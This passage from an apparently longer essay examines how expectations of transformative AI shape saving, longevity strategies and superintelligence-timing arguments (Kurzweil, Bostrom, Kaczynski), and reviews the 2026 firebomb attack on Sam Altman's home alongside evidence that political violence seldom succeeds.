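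A longer test, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which four leading laboratories released new models. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors took each release as a sign that doom or riches were closer. For 17 of the releases, forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their date for general AI earlier, either before or after the release. The falls came mainly around these 17, and yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

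In the simplest model, investors responded to an average release by lowering either their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It would be strange if faster progress in AI made people expect less growth, so perhaps the releases reassured them about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations like Maresca's, and the possibility that AI makes American government debt safer by improving the public finances, but they cannot tell which is right. There are so few releases that leaving out two or three can make the result statistically insignificant, though yields still fall.

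Investors seem to take AI seriously, but the direction of their response doesn't fit a simple story in which people expect the end and stop saving. Real rates rose over four years, but they fell around the main AI releases in most of that period. Interest rates also average over everybody with money, so a few thousand people who are certain of a date could empty their bank accounts without visibly affecting the bond market.

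### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

Many more people feared nuclear war during the Cold War than believed Camping. At the end of 1983, 52 per cent of Americans told Gallup that a world war within ten years was at least as likely as not. By 1989 the share had fallen to 29 per cent, as Russett and Slemrod (1992) report in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*.

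The economist Joel Slemrod suspected that fear of nuclear war affected how much people saved. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), he found that Americans had saved less when the threat seemed greater, but he did not consider the tests conclusive. One difficulty was measuring the threat. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he tried several measures, including the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close a group of scientists thinks the world is to catastrophe. Their view may not match what an ordinary saver fears.

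Comparing countries avoids that problem, because Gallup asked people directly. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* covers twenty rich countries from 1981 to 1984. The private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where the share of people who thought a world war was likely was 10 percentage points higher. That difference is too large to be believable as an effect of fear alone. The share of Americans who thought a world war was likely fell by 23 points between 1983 and 1989, which on this estimate should have raised saving by about nine points, but Americans saved less as the decade went on. The two polls asked slightly different questions, and other things affected saving in the 1980s, but countries that feared war probably also differed in ways the study did not capture.

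The most direct evidence comes from telephone surveys of 431 Americans in 1990. Russett and Slemrod found that people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, even after allowing for income, age and various psychological traits. Chow and colleagues cite this study as finding the reverse, apparently by mistake, since the correct result supports their argument. The result is a correlation, and people who can't save may feel gloomier about everything, including war.

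If the effect is real, it appeared among people who thought a catastrophe was possible but had no date for it. Many of them still saved. They seem to have discounted the time after the feared event, as Camping's followers did, but by much less.

### What people are changing because of AI

Recent surveys show that many people worry about AI and their finances. *Why Gen Z's wealth-building future could be threatened by AI* (Cameron) reports an October 2026 survey by TIAA, a pension provider, in which 40 per cent of respondents saw AI at work as a threat to their retirement plans. The figure was 51 per cent among Gen Z, the youngest adults, a result also described in *Just a few years into working* (Fore, 2026). *Younger Americans fear AI's retirement impact, Thrivent finds* (Cohen, 2026) covers a July survey in which nearly half of Americans doubted that they would ever fully retire, and younger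 people were especially afraid that AI would take their jobs.

These people expect to grow old and are afraid of being poor when they do. Camping's followers expected almost the opposite. This fear could lead people to save more, but the surveys measure worry, which is weak evidence of whether they save more or less.

One survey that did ask about behaviour is less reassuring than it seems. U.S. Bank asked 5,000 American adults when they started building wealth, and Cameron reports an average age of 19 for Gen Z, 25 for millennials and 29 for Generation X. But the oldest members of Gen Z are still in their twenties, so their average leaves out anyone who will start later. That would make it look early even if young people's habits had not changed.

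Most of the clear cases of people changing their plans are anecdotes. Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, no longer saves for retirement (Wilkins, 2026, *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*). He has put nothing into his workplace pension for a decade, according to *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement* (Tiarsmith, 2026), so he stopped years before ChatGPT existed. *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity* (Esposito) reports only that he puts the odds of AI ending humanity above 50 per cent. That is less certainty than Camping had or the headlines imply, and Soares stopped saving without being certain of a date.

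Musk starts from the opposite forecast but reaches a similar conclusion about saving. He thinks machines will produce so much, so cheaply, that people may not need to save for retirement. Varghese, in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, replies that cheaper services help, but changes in a person's pay and largest bills matter more. Soares and Musk fit the two kinds of non-saver that Chow and colleagues described, though both are famous for their views on AI and neither is a typical saver.

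Some people have also changed their education. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Alice Blair, who started at MIT in 2023, had left because she feared AI might kill her before she could graduate. She took a job at an AI safety organisation. Like the Martinezes, she gave up something that would benefit her after the expected end and found a use for the time before it, but unlike them, she thought her work might prevent it.

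On 18 November 2026, Annapurna asked users of LessWrong, a forum where many people expect superintelligence soon, whether any of them had stopped saving, cut their working hours or begun on a bucket list (*Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, 2026). The post received two replies in the first few hours, neither from someone who had done any of these things. One person argued that fear of a permanent underclass gives people no reason to save less. The other had become more careful with money, and pointed out that someone who sees an 80 per cent chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20 per cent.

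## Staying alive until the date

Soares stopped saving because he doubted that he would live to use the money. Kurzweil has prepared for the opposite future by trying to stay alive until the Singularity. He set out his plan in *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), which he wrote with Terry Grossman, a longevity doctor in Colorado. Existing medicine would keep a person alive until biotechnology could slow or reverse ageing, and biotechnology would then keep them alive until tiny robots could repair the body from inside.

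People trying to live until the Singularity have only present medicine to use for now. Kurzweil and Grossman recommended frequent blood tests, a diet low in sugar, exercise, less stress, alkaline water and a great many supplements. Their later book *Transcend* (2009) rearranged the advice into nine steps and added newer technologies. Kurzweil started early because his father had died of heart disease at 58 and he himself had developed type 2 diabetes at 35. By 2005 he was taking 250 pills a day and having about six intravenous treatments a week. By 2024 he had cut the pills to about 80 a day.

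### Escape velocity

The plan aims to reach longevity escape velocity, when medicine adds at least one year to remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. Suppose a person has 20 years left and medicine adds a fraction x of a year for each year they live. Their remaining life expectancy then falls by 1 − x years annually, so they live another 20/(1 − x) years. If medicine adds four months a year, they live another 30 years instead of 20, and if it adds nine-tenths of a year, they live another 200. If it adds a full year, their remaining life expectancy never falls.

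An adult's yearly risk of death roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so medicine would have to cut death rates by about 8 per cent a year just to cancel out ageing. Even then, a man who was 84 when those cuts began would keep facing the risk of an 84-year-old, about 9 per cent a year. Half of such men would be dead within about seven years. To do better, they would need treatments that made them biologically younger.

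The Social Security Administration's *2026 Long Range Demographic Assumptions* (2026) assumes that American death rates will fall by 0.73 per cent a year over most of the next 75 years in its central case, and by 1.24 per cent in its fastest. To reach escape velocity, death rates would have to fall about eleven times as fast as in the central case.

Kurzweil's 2024 book put escape velocity at 2030, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024). In October 2025 he told an audience at MIT that it would come by "roughly 2032" (MIT News), and Business Today gave the same date in June 2026. He expects AI to replace human medical trials with simulated ones. That could save years, but a simulation can replace a trial only if it captures the biology the trial would reveal, and much of the biology of ageing is still unknown.

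Many researchers who study ageing think Kurzweil's date is far too early. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024) that gains in life expectancy have slowed since 1990 in the countries where people live longest. They concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century unless medicine can slow ageing itself. Kurzweil thinks AI will make that possible, so past trends don't refute him. But he usually argues from trends, so it is odd that he gives such a precise date for a break with one.

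### The odds of reaching 2045

The table gives approximate chances of being alive in 2045, based on American death rates for 2023 from the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*. The "half risk" columns are for someone whose risk of death is half the average in every year.

| Age now | Age in 2045 | Men | Men, half risk | Women | Women, half risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **30** | 49 | 94% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
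| **50** | 69 | 80% | 89% | 87% | 93% |
| **70** | 89 | 28% | 53% | 39% | 62% |

Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045. An average American man of his age has about a 5 per cent chance of living that long, though Kurzweil is richer than average and gets better medical care. If escape velocity arrived at the start of 2032 and only stopped further ageing, the average man's chance would rise to about 20 per cent. So even if Kurzweil is right about 2032, a man of his age would probably die before 2045 unless medicine went on to reverse ageing.

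These chances assume that death rates stay at their 2023 level. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) explains that official tables usually apply one period's death rates to every age, because following real people from birth to death would require data from many years. If death rates fell by 0.73 per cent a year from now on, the 70-year-old man's chance would rise only from 28 to about 31 per cent.

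Ordinary habits could do much more. Yanping Li and colleagues (2018) studied about 123,000 American nurses and other health professionals over three decades. Some had never smoked, kept a healthy weight, exercised for at least half an hour a day, drank moderately and ate well. They died at about a quarter of the rate of people who did none of these things. Most people are somewhere in between, so halving an average person's risk is a generous estimate of what good habits can do. Even that may be too high, because illness makes it harder to exercise, which probably explains some of the difference between the groups. Taking up running at 70 also can't undo the damage from forty years of smoking.

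Halving a 30-year-old's risk of dying adds only one to three percentage points to the chance of reaching 2045, because nearly everyone that age will reach it anyway. Alex was probably not risking much by giving up running if the Singularity comes in 2045, but he was risking a good deal more if it comes in 2075.

The evidence for supplements is much worse. A Cochrane review in 2012 combined 78 randomised trials of antioxidant supplements, with almost 300,000 participants, and found no reduction in deaths. Beta carotene and vitamin E seemed to increase deaths slightly. In a Finnish trial of male smokers, those who took beta carotene developed 18 per cent more lung cancers. Some supplements help people with a deficiency, and a doctor can test for that. But nobody has run a trial of anything like Kurzweil's full regime, and its effects would be hard to predict from trials of single pills, because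 eighty substances form 3,160 pairs, any of which might interact. Kurzweil's own survival to 78 is weak evidence that his regime works, since most men who reach 57, his age in 2005, also reach 78.

### What a small chance of a vast life is worth

A person might accept all this and still take the pills. Kurzweil has written that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born. Suppose that anyone alive in 2045 has a 10 per cent chance of gaining 1,000 healthy years. Reaching 2045 then adds 100 years on average, so raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point adds one year. If the possible gain is a million years, the same percentage point adds 1,000 years, which is more than anyone could give up, so almost any sacrifice before 2045 seems worthwhile.

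This is the best argument for the survival half of step 4, and its arithmetic is correct. But by the same reasoning, anyone could make an offer unbeatable by promising a big enough prize. If a stranger promises you a billion years of life in return for your savings, and you think there is a one in a million chance he is telling the truth, the offer is worth 1,000 years on average. Philosophers call this kind of offer Pascal's mugging. Most people would refuse to pay, but they disagree about which rule of rational choice justifies refusing. One possible rule, ignoring probabilities below some threshold, would justify refusing the stranger but not dismissing a 10 per cent chance of 1,000 years.

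A large prize also magnifies mistakes. If a pill is equally likely to raise or lower someone's chance of reaching 2045 by a tenth of a percentage point, its expected value is zero however long the prize lasts. If it is slightly more likely to do harm, as beta carotene is for smokers, the prospect of living a million years makes the expected loss very large. So even someone who cares only about survival has more reason to choose well-tested habits than untested pills.

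If a person discounts the future, valuing each year 3 per cent less than the year before it, an endless life starting in 2045 is worth about 19 years today. With a 10 per cent chance of getting it, raising the chance of surviving until then by one percentage point is worth about a week. At that discount rate, a million years is hardly better than a thousand, so promising a longer life adds little to the argument. But it is debatable whether people should care less about a year of their own life only because it comes later. Someone who is now 30 may regret at 60 having discounted so heavily.

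The regime also takes time from the life a person already has. An hour a day until 2045 adds up to about fourteen months of waking life. That time isn't lost if it is spent walking with a friend, but it is if it goes on intravenous drips or worrying about them. The habits with the best evidence are worth adopting even if the Singularity never happens, because they make people healthier now. The extreme measures have the weakest evidence and make sense only if the Singularity brings a vast lifespan.

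The calculation also applies to other people's survival, so a doctor does ten times as much good by keeping ten patients alive until 2045 as by surviving until then herself.

### Dates that fall just in time

Someone who badly wants to live until an event may also be tempted to believe it will come soon. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that colleagues who hoped to copy their minds into computers expected the technology to arrive shortly before they were likely to die. She presented the pattern in a 1993 talk but did not keep the data. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she had plotted each person's predicted date against the year they would turn seventy, and the two matched in every case.

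Kelly named a law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had seen the same hope among people writing about other technologies. In The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly proposed that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. His chart supports only a much weaker claim, since about half of its forecasters expected the Singularity before they died, even assuming they would all live to 100. Kurzweil's date fits Kelly's version of the law, since Kurzweil would be 97.

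In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested whether predicted dates for human-level AI cluster around the predictor's expected death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12, or 22 per cent, fell within five years either side of that date. This is little more than the roughly one-fifth that would fall there if predictions were spread evenly over fifty years. An earlier version of the test, in *AI timeline predictions*, found 6 out of 37.

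AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* used another method on a later version of the same data. If people predicted that AI would arrive at the end of their own lives, older forecasters would expect it much sooner than younger ones. But the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

Armstrong and Sotala found instead that 34 of 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. They suggested that such a date makes a forecaster's work seem relevant but is too distant to prove the forecaster wrong during their career. They also reported that experts and amateurs made similar predictions, but AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, which Armstrong and Sotala accept. The error doesn't affect the count of 34, which combines both groups.

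These tests don't quite settle whether wishful thinking influenced Kurzweil's prediction, because they concern human-level AI, which need not save anybody's life. AI Impacts points out that wishful thinking could be stronger for events that would save lives, such as copying a mind into a computer. Kurzweil's date of 2045 is for such an event, as were the dates in Maes's lost data. Nobody has repeated her test on a good sample.

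### Kaczynski on who would keep people alive

Kurzweil's plan also assumes that somebody will provide the treatments once they exist. Kaczynski (2016) disputed this in *The techies' wet-dreams*, written in prison. He granted, for the sake of argument, that indefinite life would become technically possible within decades, whether in a human body, as a hybrid of human and machine, or as a mind copied into a computer. But he argued that many desirable things are technically possible and never happen. The world could already feed and house everyone, he wrote, but governments and companies are too busy competing for power to do it.

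He called such organisations "self-propagating systems", meaning systems that act to survive and spread. In the long run, he argued, competition removes those that spend resources on people who bring them no advantage. Once machines do every useful job more cheaply, a system that keeps people alive would lose to one that doesn't. Wealth would not protect the elite, because they would be useless too. Merging with machines would not help either, because a hybrid's human parts would survive only while they were worth the resources they used. Emotions such as love and compassion would be the first to go.

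Governments already look after many people who produce nothing, including the very old and the severely disabled. Kaczynski anticipated this objection and answered that governments still need the majority, who feel compassion and would resent any system that planned to discard them in old age. Once nobody is useful, he argued, governments will no longer need to avoid offending the majority. As early signs, he cited newspaper reports of cuts to pensions and benefits, mostly from 2011 onwards, though the 2008 financial crisis is a more ordinary explanation for many of those cuts.

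This extends Vinge's competition argument past the Singularity, and it needs similar conditions. Keeping people alive must also take enough resources to decide who wins. Suppose a system that could grow by 30 per cent a year uses a thousandth of that growth on its people, and so grows by 29.97 per cent. After a thousand years it is only about a fifth smaller than a rival that let its people die. A gap that size might decide a close war, but it takes a thousand years to develop, which leaves a long time to make other arrangements.

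Kaczynski's argument is stronger for the years just after machines replace workers. Feeding and housing everyone would still take a large share of what the economy produced, so a ruthless competitor could gain an advantage by refusing to do it. People would be losing their power to strike or rebel at about the same time. He was right that surviving until 2045 is not enough. A survivor also needs someone with a reason to keep them alive, or a law that still binds those in charge. People have more power to secure such a law while governments and companies still need them, so even a purely selfish person has a reason to care about politics before the Singularity.

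### Bostrom's risky surgery

Kurzweil asks how one person can live until superintelligence arrives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when it should arrive if the only aim is to benefit people who are already alive. He thinks building it is like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, not like Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

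In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would extend the 40 years only to 60, the limit drops to 33 per cent.

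Besides launching now or never, Bostrom next considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs the deaths in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If it starts at 20 per cent, the best delay is about eight months. In both cases, the chance of killing everyone is still nearly 19 per cent at the best time to launch.

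The results depend heavily on how much people value the distant future. If they discount each year by 3 per cent, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never drops from 97 to about 44 per cent. Bostrom also finds that the prospect of a better life, as well as a longer one, favours going sooner, while an aversion to gambling with one's life favours waiting. In his more detailed models, safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore favours a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

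People of different ages would want different dates. In the model where the risk falls by a tenth each year, someone with 10 years left should accept a launch at a risk of 48 per cent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it is 13 per cent. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry, and argues that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait. But a launch exposes everyone to the same danger, so launching on a 78-year-old's preferred date would impose a risk on children that they have good reason to refuse.

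The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. For a rough estimate of their effect, suppose that humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years with eight billion people alive at any time, and that a year of their lives counts the same as a year of ours. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97 per cent to about 12 per cent, or to about 0.14 per cent if humanity would last a million years. Bostrom acknowledges that he has left future people for later work. Haggstrom thinks this makes it too easy to disown conclusions that policymakers may take literally.

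Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom counts years of good life rather than what people want, and that he never mentions their consent. Haggstrom would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. It's hard to imagine most people accepting a 95 per cent risk of death for a chance at a thousand years. Readers raised similar objections in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a faint hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not see the perspective as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view.

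The simple model's use of averages creates another problem. Bostrom notes that his figure for the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In that case, few people would compare the gamble to surgery, but killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years would count as an improvement under the model, because the average would be 42 years instead of 40.

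Even so, I think Bostrom is right about one thing that his critics tend to pass over, which is that delay has victims too.

 

Kurzweil's forecast matters to Bostrom's because far fewer people would die waiting if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for a safer launch. Someone who expects escape velocity by 2032 therefore has much less reason to hurry.

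The people who decide whether to deploy AGI may not weigh the risks and benefits for everyone. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that it is rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to take bigger risks than is rational for humanity as a whole. Bostrom does not recommend a policy based on his numbers, partly because attempts to impose a pause could backfire. One danger he lists is that campaigning for a pause could lead some people to violence.

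## Violence against technology, from Kaczynski to the 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home

Bostrom's worry has some basis, because people have already killed to try to stop technology. Kaczynski killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995, as the philosopher Ole Martin Moen recounts in *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019). He had taught mathematics at Berkeley before moving to a cabin in the Montana woods. In 1995 he threatened more killings unless newspapers printed his 35,000-word manifesto, and The Washington Post published it on the FBI's recommendation. Relatives recognised his way of arguing and contacted the police. He pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in prison in 2023.

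### Kaczynski's argument

In *Industrial Society and Its Future*, Kaczynski (1995) called the Industrial Revolution and its consequences "a disaster for the human race". He argued that people evolved to live in small groups and meet their needs by their own efforts. A hungry hunter can look for food, but a modern person can do nothing about a nuclear accident or a recession. Kaczynski thought of freedom as control over the things one's life depends on. He also argued that industry removes the struggle for necessities, so people invent substitutes that never really satisfy them, such as scientific research or getting richer than they need to be.

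He did not believe reform could fix this, because people lose their freedom in small steps, and each new technology looks worthwhile when it arrives. The first cars were useful to their owners, but cities grew in ways that made walking difficult, so more people had to buy cars. Few people would refuse a genetic treatment for a hereditary disease, yet he feared that a long series of such treatments would turn human beings into engineered products.

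In his 2016 book *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski also argued that nobody can steer technology. To control a society's development, a government would have to predict it, and he thought no society can predict its own behaviour for long. Like Vinge, he believed that groups that hold back lose ground to their competitors. A group that gives up fossil fuels, for example, leaves more of them for its rivals. He concluded that a small, committed movement should bring the whole system down and return people to technology that a village can maintain by itself, such as water wheels. He accepted that this would cause enormous suffering.

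### A resister who did not expect the Singularity

Kaczynski agreed with much of Vinge's argument but did not think the Singularity was certain. In 1995 he wrote that the industrial system might survive or might break down. If it survived and produced intelligent machines, he expected the machines to replace people or keep them like domestic animals.

Kaczynski later became confident that the technological system would break down. In *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (2011), he argued that competition among self-propagating systems, such as nations and companies, favours those that seize short-term advantages without regard to long-term damage. Once fast transport and communication let the largest of them operate everywhere, he thought, the damage would be worldwide and no untouched region would be left from which to recover. He also used the idea of self-propagating systems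 to dispute Kurzweil's hopes of immortality.

Kaczynski gave his reason for killing people to bring down a system that he expected to destroy itself in *Forward to Technological Slavery*. He wrote that the longer the system expands, the worse its eventual collapse will be, so "a lesser disaster now will avert a greater one later". He therefore thought that people could affect when the system ended and how many would die. This contradicts step 1 of the argument, so the most famous person to choose force rejected the premise that supposedly leaves force as one of only two options.

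His own forecast has a similar weakness. If no society can predict its development, it is hard to see how he could know that this one will collapse, or that a revolution would make the collapse milder. Groups would also compete again afterwards, and the first to rebuild its industry would have an advantage. Kaczynski conceded in the manifesto that industrial society might return, but thought it useless to worry about events 500 or 1,000 years away.

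### What Moen accepts and rejects

Moen thinks some of Kaczynski's worries are reasonable. Technology has changed human life very quickly, often for the worse, and nobody can foresee its long-term effects. No one knew, for example, that the printing press would set off the Reformation. Moen also agrees that rivals have an incentive to use a technology before anyone can regulate it. He finds similar concerns in Bostrom and the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who both favour using technology to enhance people. The computer scientist Bill Joy condemned the murders but saw some merit in Kaczynski's reasoning.

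Moen mainly objects to the values behind the case for violence. Kaczynski admitted that people in pre-industrial societies were powerless against disease, but said that they could accept it "stoically". Moen asks why people today could not be equally stoic about bureaucracy or pollution. Kaczynski's answer was that disease is nobody's fault, whereas other people impose the problems of modern life. Moen replies that this difference matters for deciding whom to blame, but not for Kaczynski's comparison of how well people live, since a child who dies of smallpox loses as much as one who dies in a factory fire.

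Kaczynski applied the same double standard to the freedom to leave. He accepted that anyone may legally live in the wild, as he did himself, but claimed that this freedom is worthless because society grants it. By that standard, nothing an industrial society does can count in its favour. Moen also complains that Kaczynski leaves out benefits such as the doubling of life expectancy. This is slightly unfair, since the manifesto's opening paragraph mentions longer lives, but Kaczynski gives them almost no weight.

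These values explain why Kaczynski could recommend a revolution that was unlikely to succeed. Moen compares him to a prisoner in a concentration camp, who should try to escape even if the attempt will probably fail, because everything good is outside. On more ordinary values, people have much to lose from such a revolution, because billions of them depend on artificial fertiliser, clean water and antibiotics, and many would die without them.

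Moen's objection is weaker against someone who fears that AI will kill everyone, because people don't need unusual values to think extinction is terrible. But most people also think it is wrong to murder someone to prevent a harm that is merely forecast, and they have good reason to. Experts disagree about these forecasts, and a society in which anyone may kill on the basis of their own forecast would be extremely dangerous. Even someone who rejects that rule needs evidence that violence would make extinction less likely. As with Kurzweil's untested pills, high stakes strengthen the case against an act that is more likely to do harm than good.

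### The attack of April 2026

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing it. According to Villalobos's *Criminal Complaint* (2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, Moreno-Gama then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

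According to Villalobos, the suspect was carrying a document he had apparently written, which named Altman and other AI executives and investors. In it he said he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to call on others to do the same. In one part he discussed "our impending extinction" at the hands of AI. Another part was a letter telling Altman, if he survived, to take it as a sign that he should redeem himself.

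If the accused wrote this, he apparently thought that extinction was close but avoidable, since it makes little sense to ask Altman to change his ways if nothing Altman does can matter. But his lawyers say he was suffering from acute psychosis, so he may not have had a consistent philosophy.

California charged him with eight offences, including attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder. *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (Rodriguez, Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that the attempted murder counts concern Altman and a security guard at the house. Federal prosecutors added charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, said in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal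 Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that it would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he had acted to change public policy.

He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. A judge later refused to release him before trial, saying that he might be seriously mentally ill but that the public needed protection (Courthouse News, *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*). The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, had said there was no evidence of mental illness and described him as someone who understood "what he believed his mission to be" (quoted in Courthouse News, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home appears*). On 8 July the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment instead of prosecution, but his defence was not seeking it at that stage. The judge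 set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). At a preliminary hearing, a judge decides only whether there is enough evidence for a trial, so no court had yet ruled on his guilt.

### How the campaigners responded

Groups that want to stop or slow AI condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called it "utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, also had to explain its connection to the accused, who had posted on its public chat server. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said that he had written 34 messages in about two years and had never held a role or attended an event. None of the messages explicitly called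 for violence, but moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one.

Stop AI, a separate group that has favoured civil disobedience, said that he had joined its forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told that it would. Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI had told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that one of Stop AI's co-founders had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Stop AI had itself warned AI companies that the co-founder might be dangerous, according to statements collected in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*.

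Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows these groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing people who want to regulate technology with people who want to destroy it. A forecast of extinction may well frighten an unstable person into violence, but that doesn't affect whether the forecast is right. Scientists can't reasonably keep quiet about a danger because someone might react violently.

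PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, likewise told Goldman that her group gives people "something other than violence to do". Their claim is plausible, but one case can't show it, and both groups have an interest in making it. Believing that lawful action is useless seems more dangerous than believing that AI is dangerous, because it leaves a frightened person with only despair or force.

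### How often violence succeeds

Kaczynski gained an audience by killing. In a passage reprinted in Agenda Publications' *Unabomber Condensed*, he wrote that publishers would probably have rejected his writings without the violence, and that "we've had to kill people" to make a lasting impression. People still read the manifesto, but the industrial society he wanted to end has grown a great deal since 1995.

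His failure fits a wider pattern. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms examined 28 groups that the American government had designated as foreign terrorist organisations. He judged that they had achieved three of their 42 political goals, or 7 per cent. The successes all went to groups that mostly attacked soldiers rather than civilians. Abrahms argued that when a group kills civilians, the public sees no point in making concessions because it concludes that the group wants to destroy its society, which Kaczynski did want to do.

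Because this sample comes from a government list of active terrorist groups, it leaves out movements that had already won, such as the one that drove France out of Algeria. A low success rate also doesn't prove that violence caused the failures, because many of these groups had such ambitious goals that they might have failed by any method. Abrahms answered part of this criticism in 2012 with a study of 125 violent campaigns, which again found that attacks on civilians made concessions less likely. But the economists Eric Gould and Esteban Klor found in 2010 that terrorist attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory, although very deadly attacks had the reverse effect.

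Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53 per cent succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. They attributed much of the difference to the campaigns' size. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants, roughly four times as many as the average violent one, because far more people will join a march than an armed group.

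Critics reply that movements may turn to violence where peaceful methods have no chance, which would make violence look less effective than it is. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley also showed in 2018 that many supposedly nonviolent campaigns included riots, which blurs the line between the two categories. Both methods have done worse more recently, but nonviolence has kept an advantage. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that about a third of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, compared with fewer than a tenth of violent ones.

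None of these campaigns tried to stop a technology. The closest historical cases are the English machine-breakers, whose record is mixed. Lubrano told Goldman that the Luddites, early nineteenth-century textile workers, turned to violence after others ignored their concerns about how employers were introducing machines. Parliament responded in 1812 by making machine-breaking punishable by death, and the textile industry kept mechanising.

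The farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines across southern England in 1830 did better. In *Captain Swing* (1969), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged theirs the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century, because many farmers did not bring the machines back for years. But those farmers had little reason to want the machines, because labour was cheap and local taxpayers had to support unemployed workers anyway. A company that gave up advanced AI would lose far more, and its rivals abroad would still have it.

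### Whether violence helps the moderates

Violence might also work indirectly, by making peaceful campaigners look reasonable. The sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, that movements often produce a radical wing, which can give moderates more credibility. He thought the movement against AI was gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people criticised its violent fringe.

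Experiments give this idea some support. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg asked almost 2,800 people about invented groups in the animal rights and climate movements. Participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about another group that used radical tactics, such as destroying property. But reading about an invented group is very different from learning that someone has attacked a real family's home, and more support for a group may not change the law.

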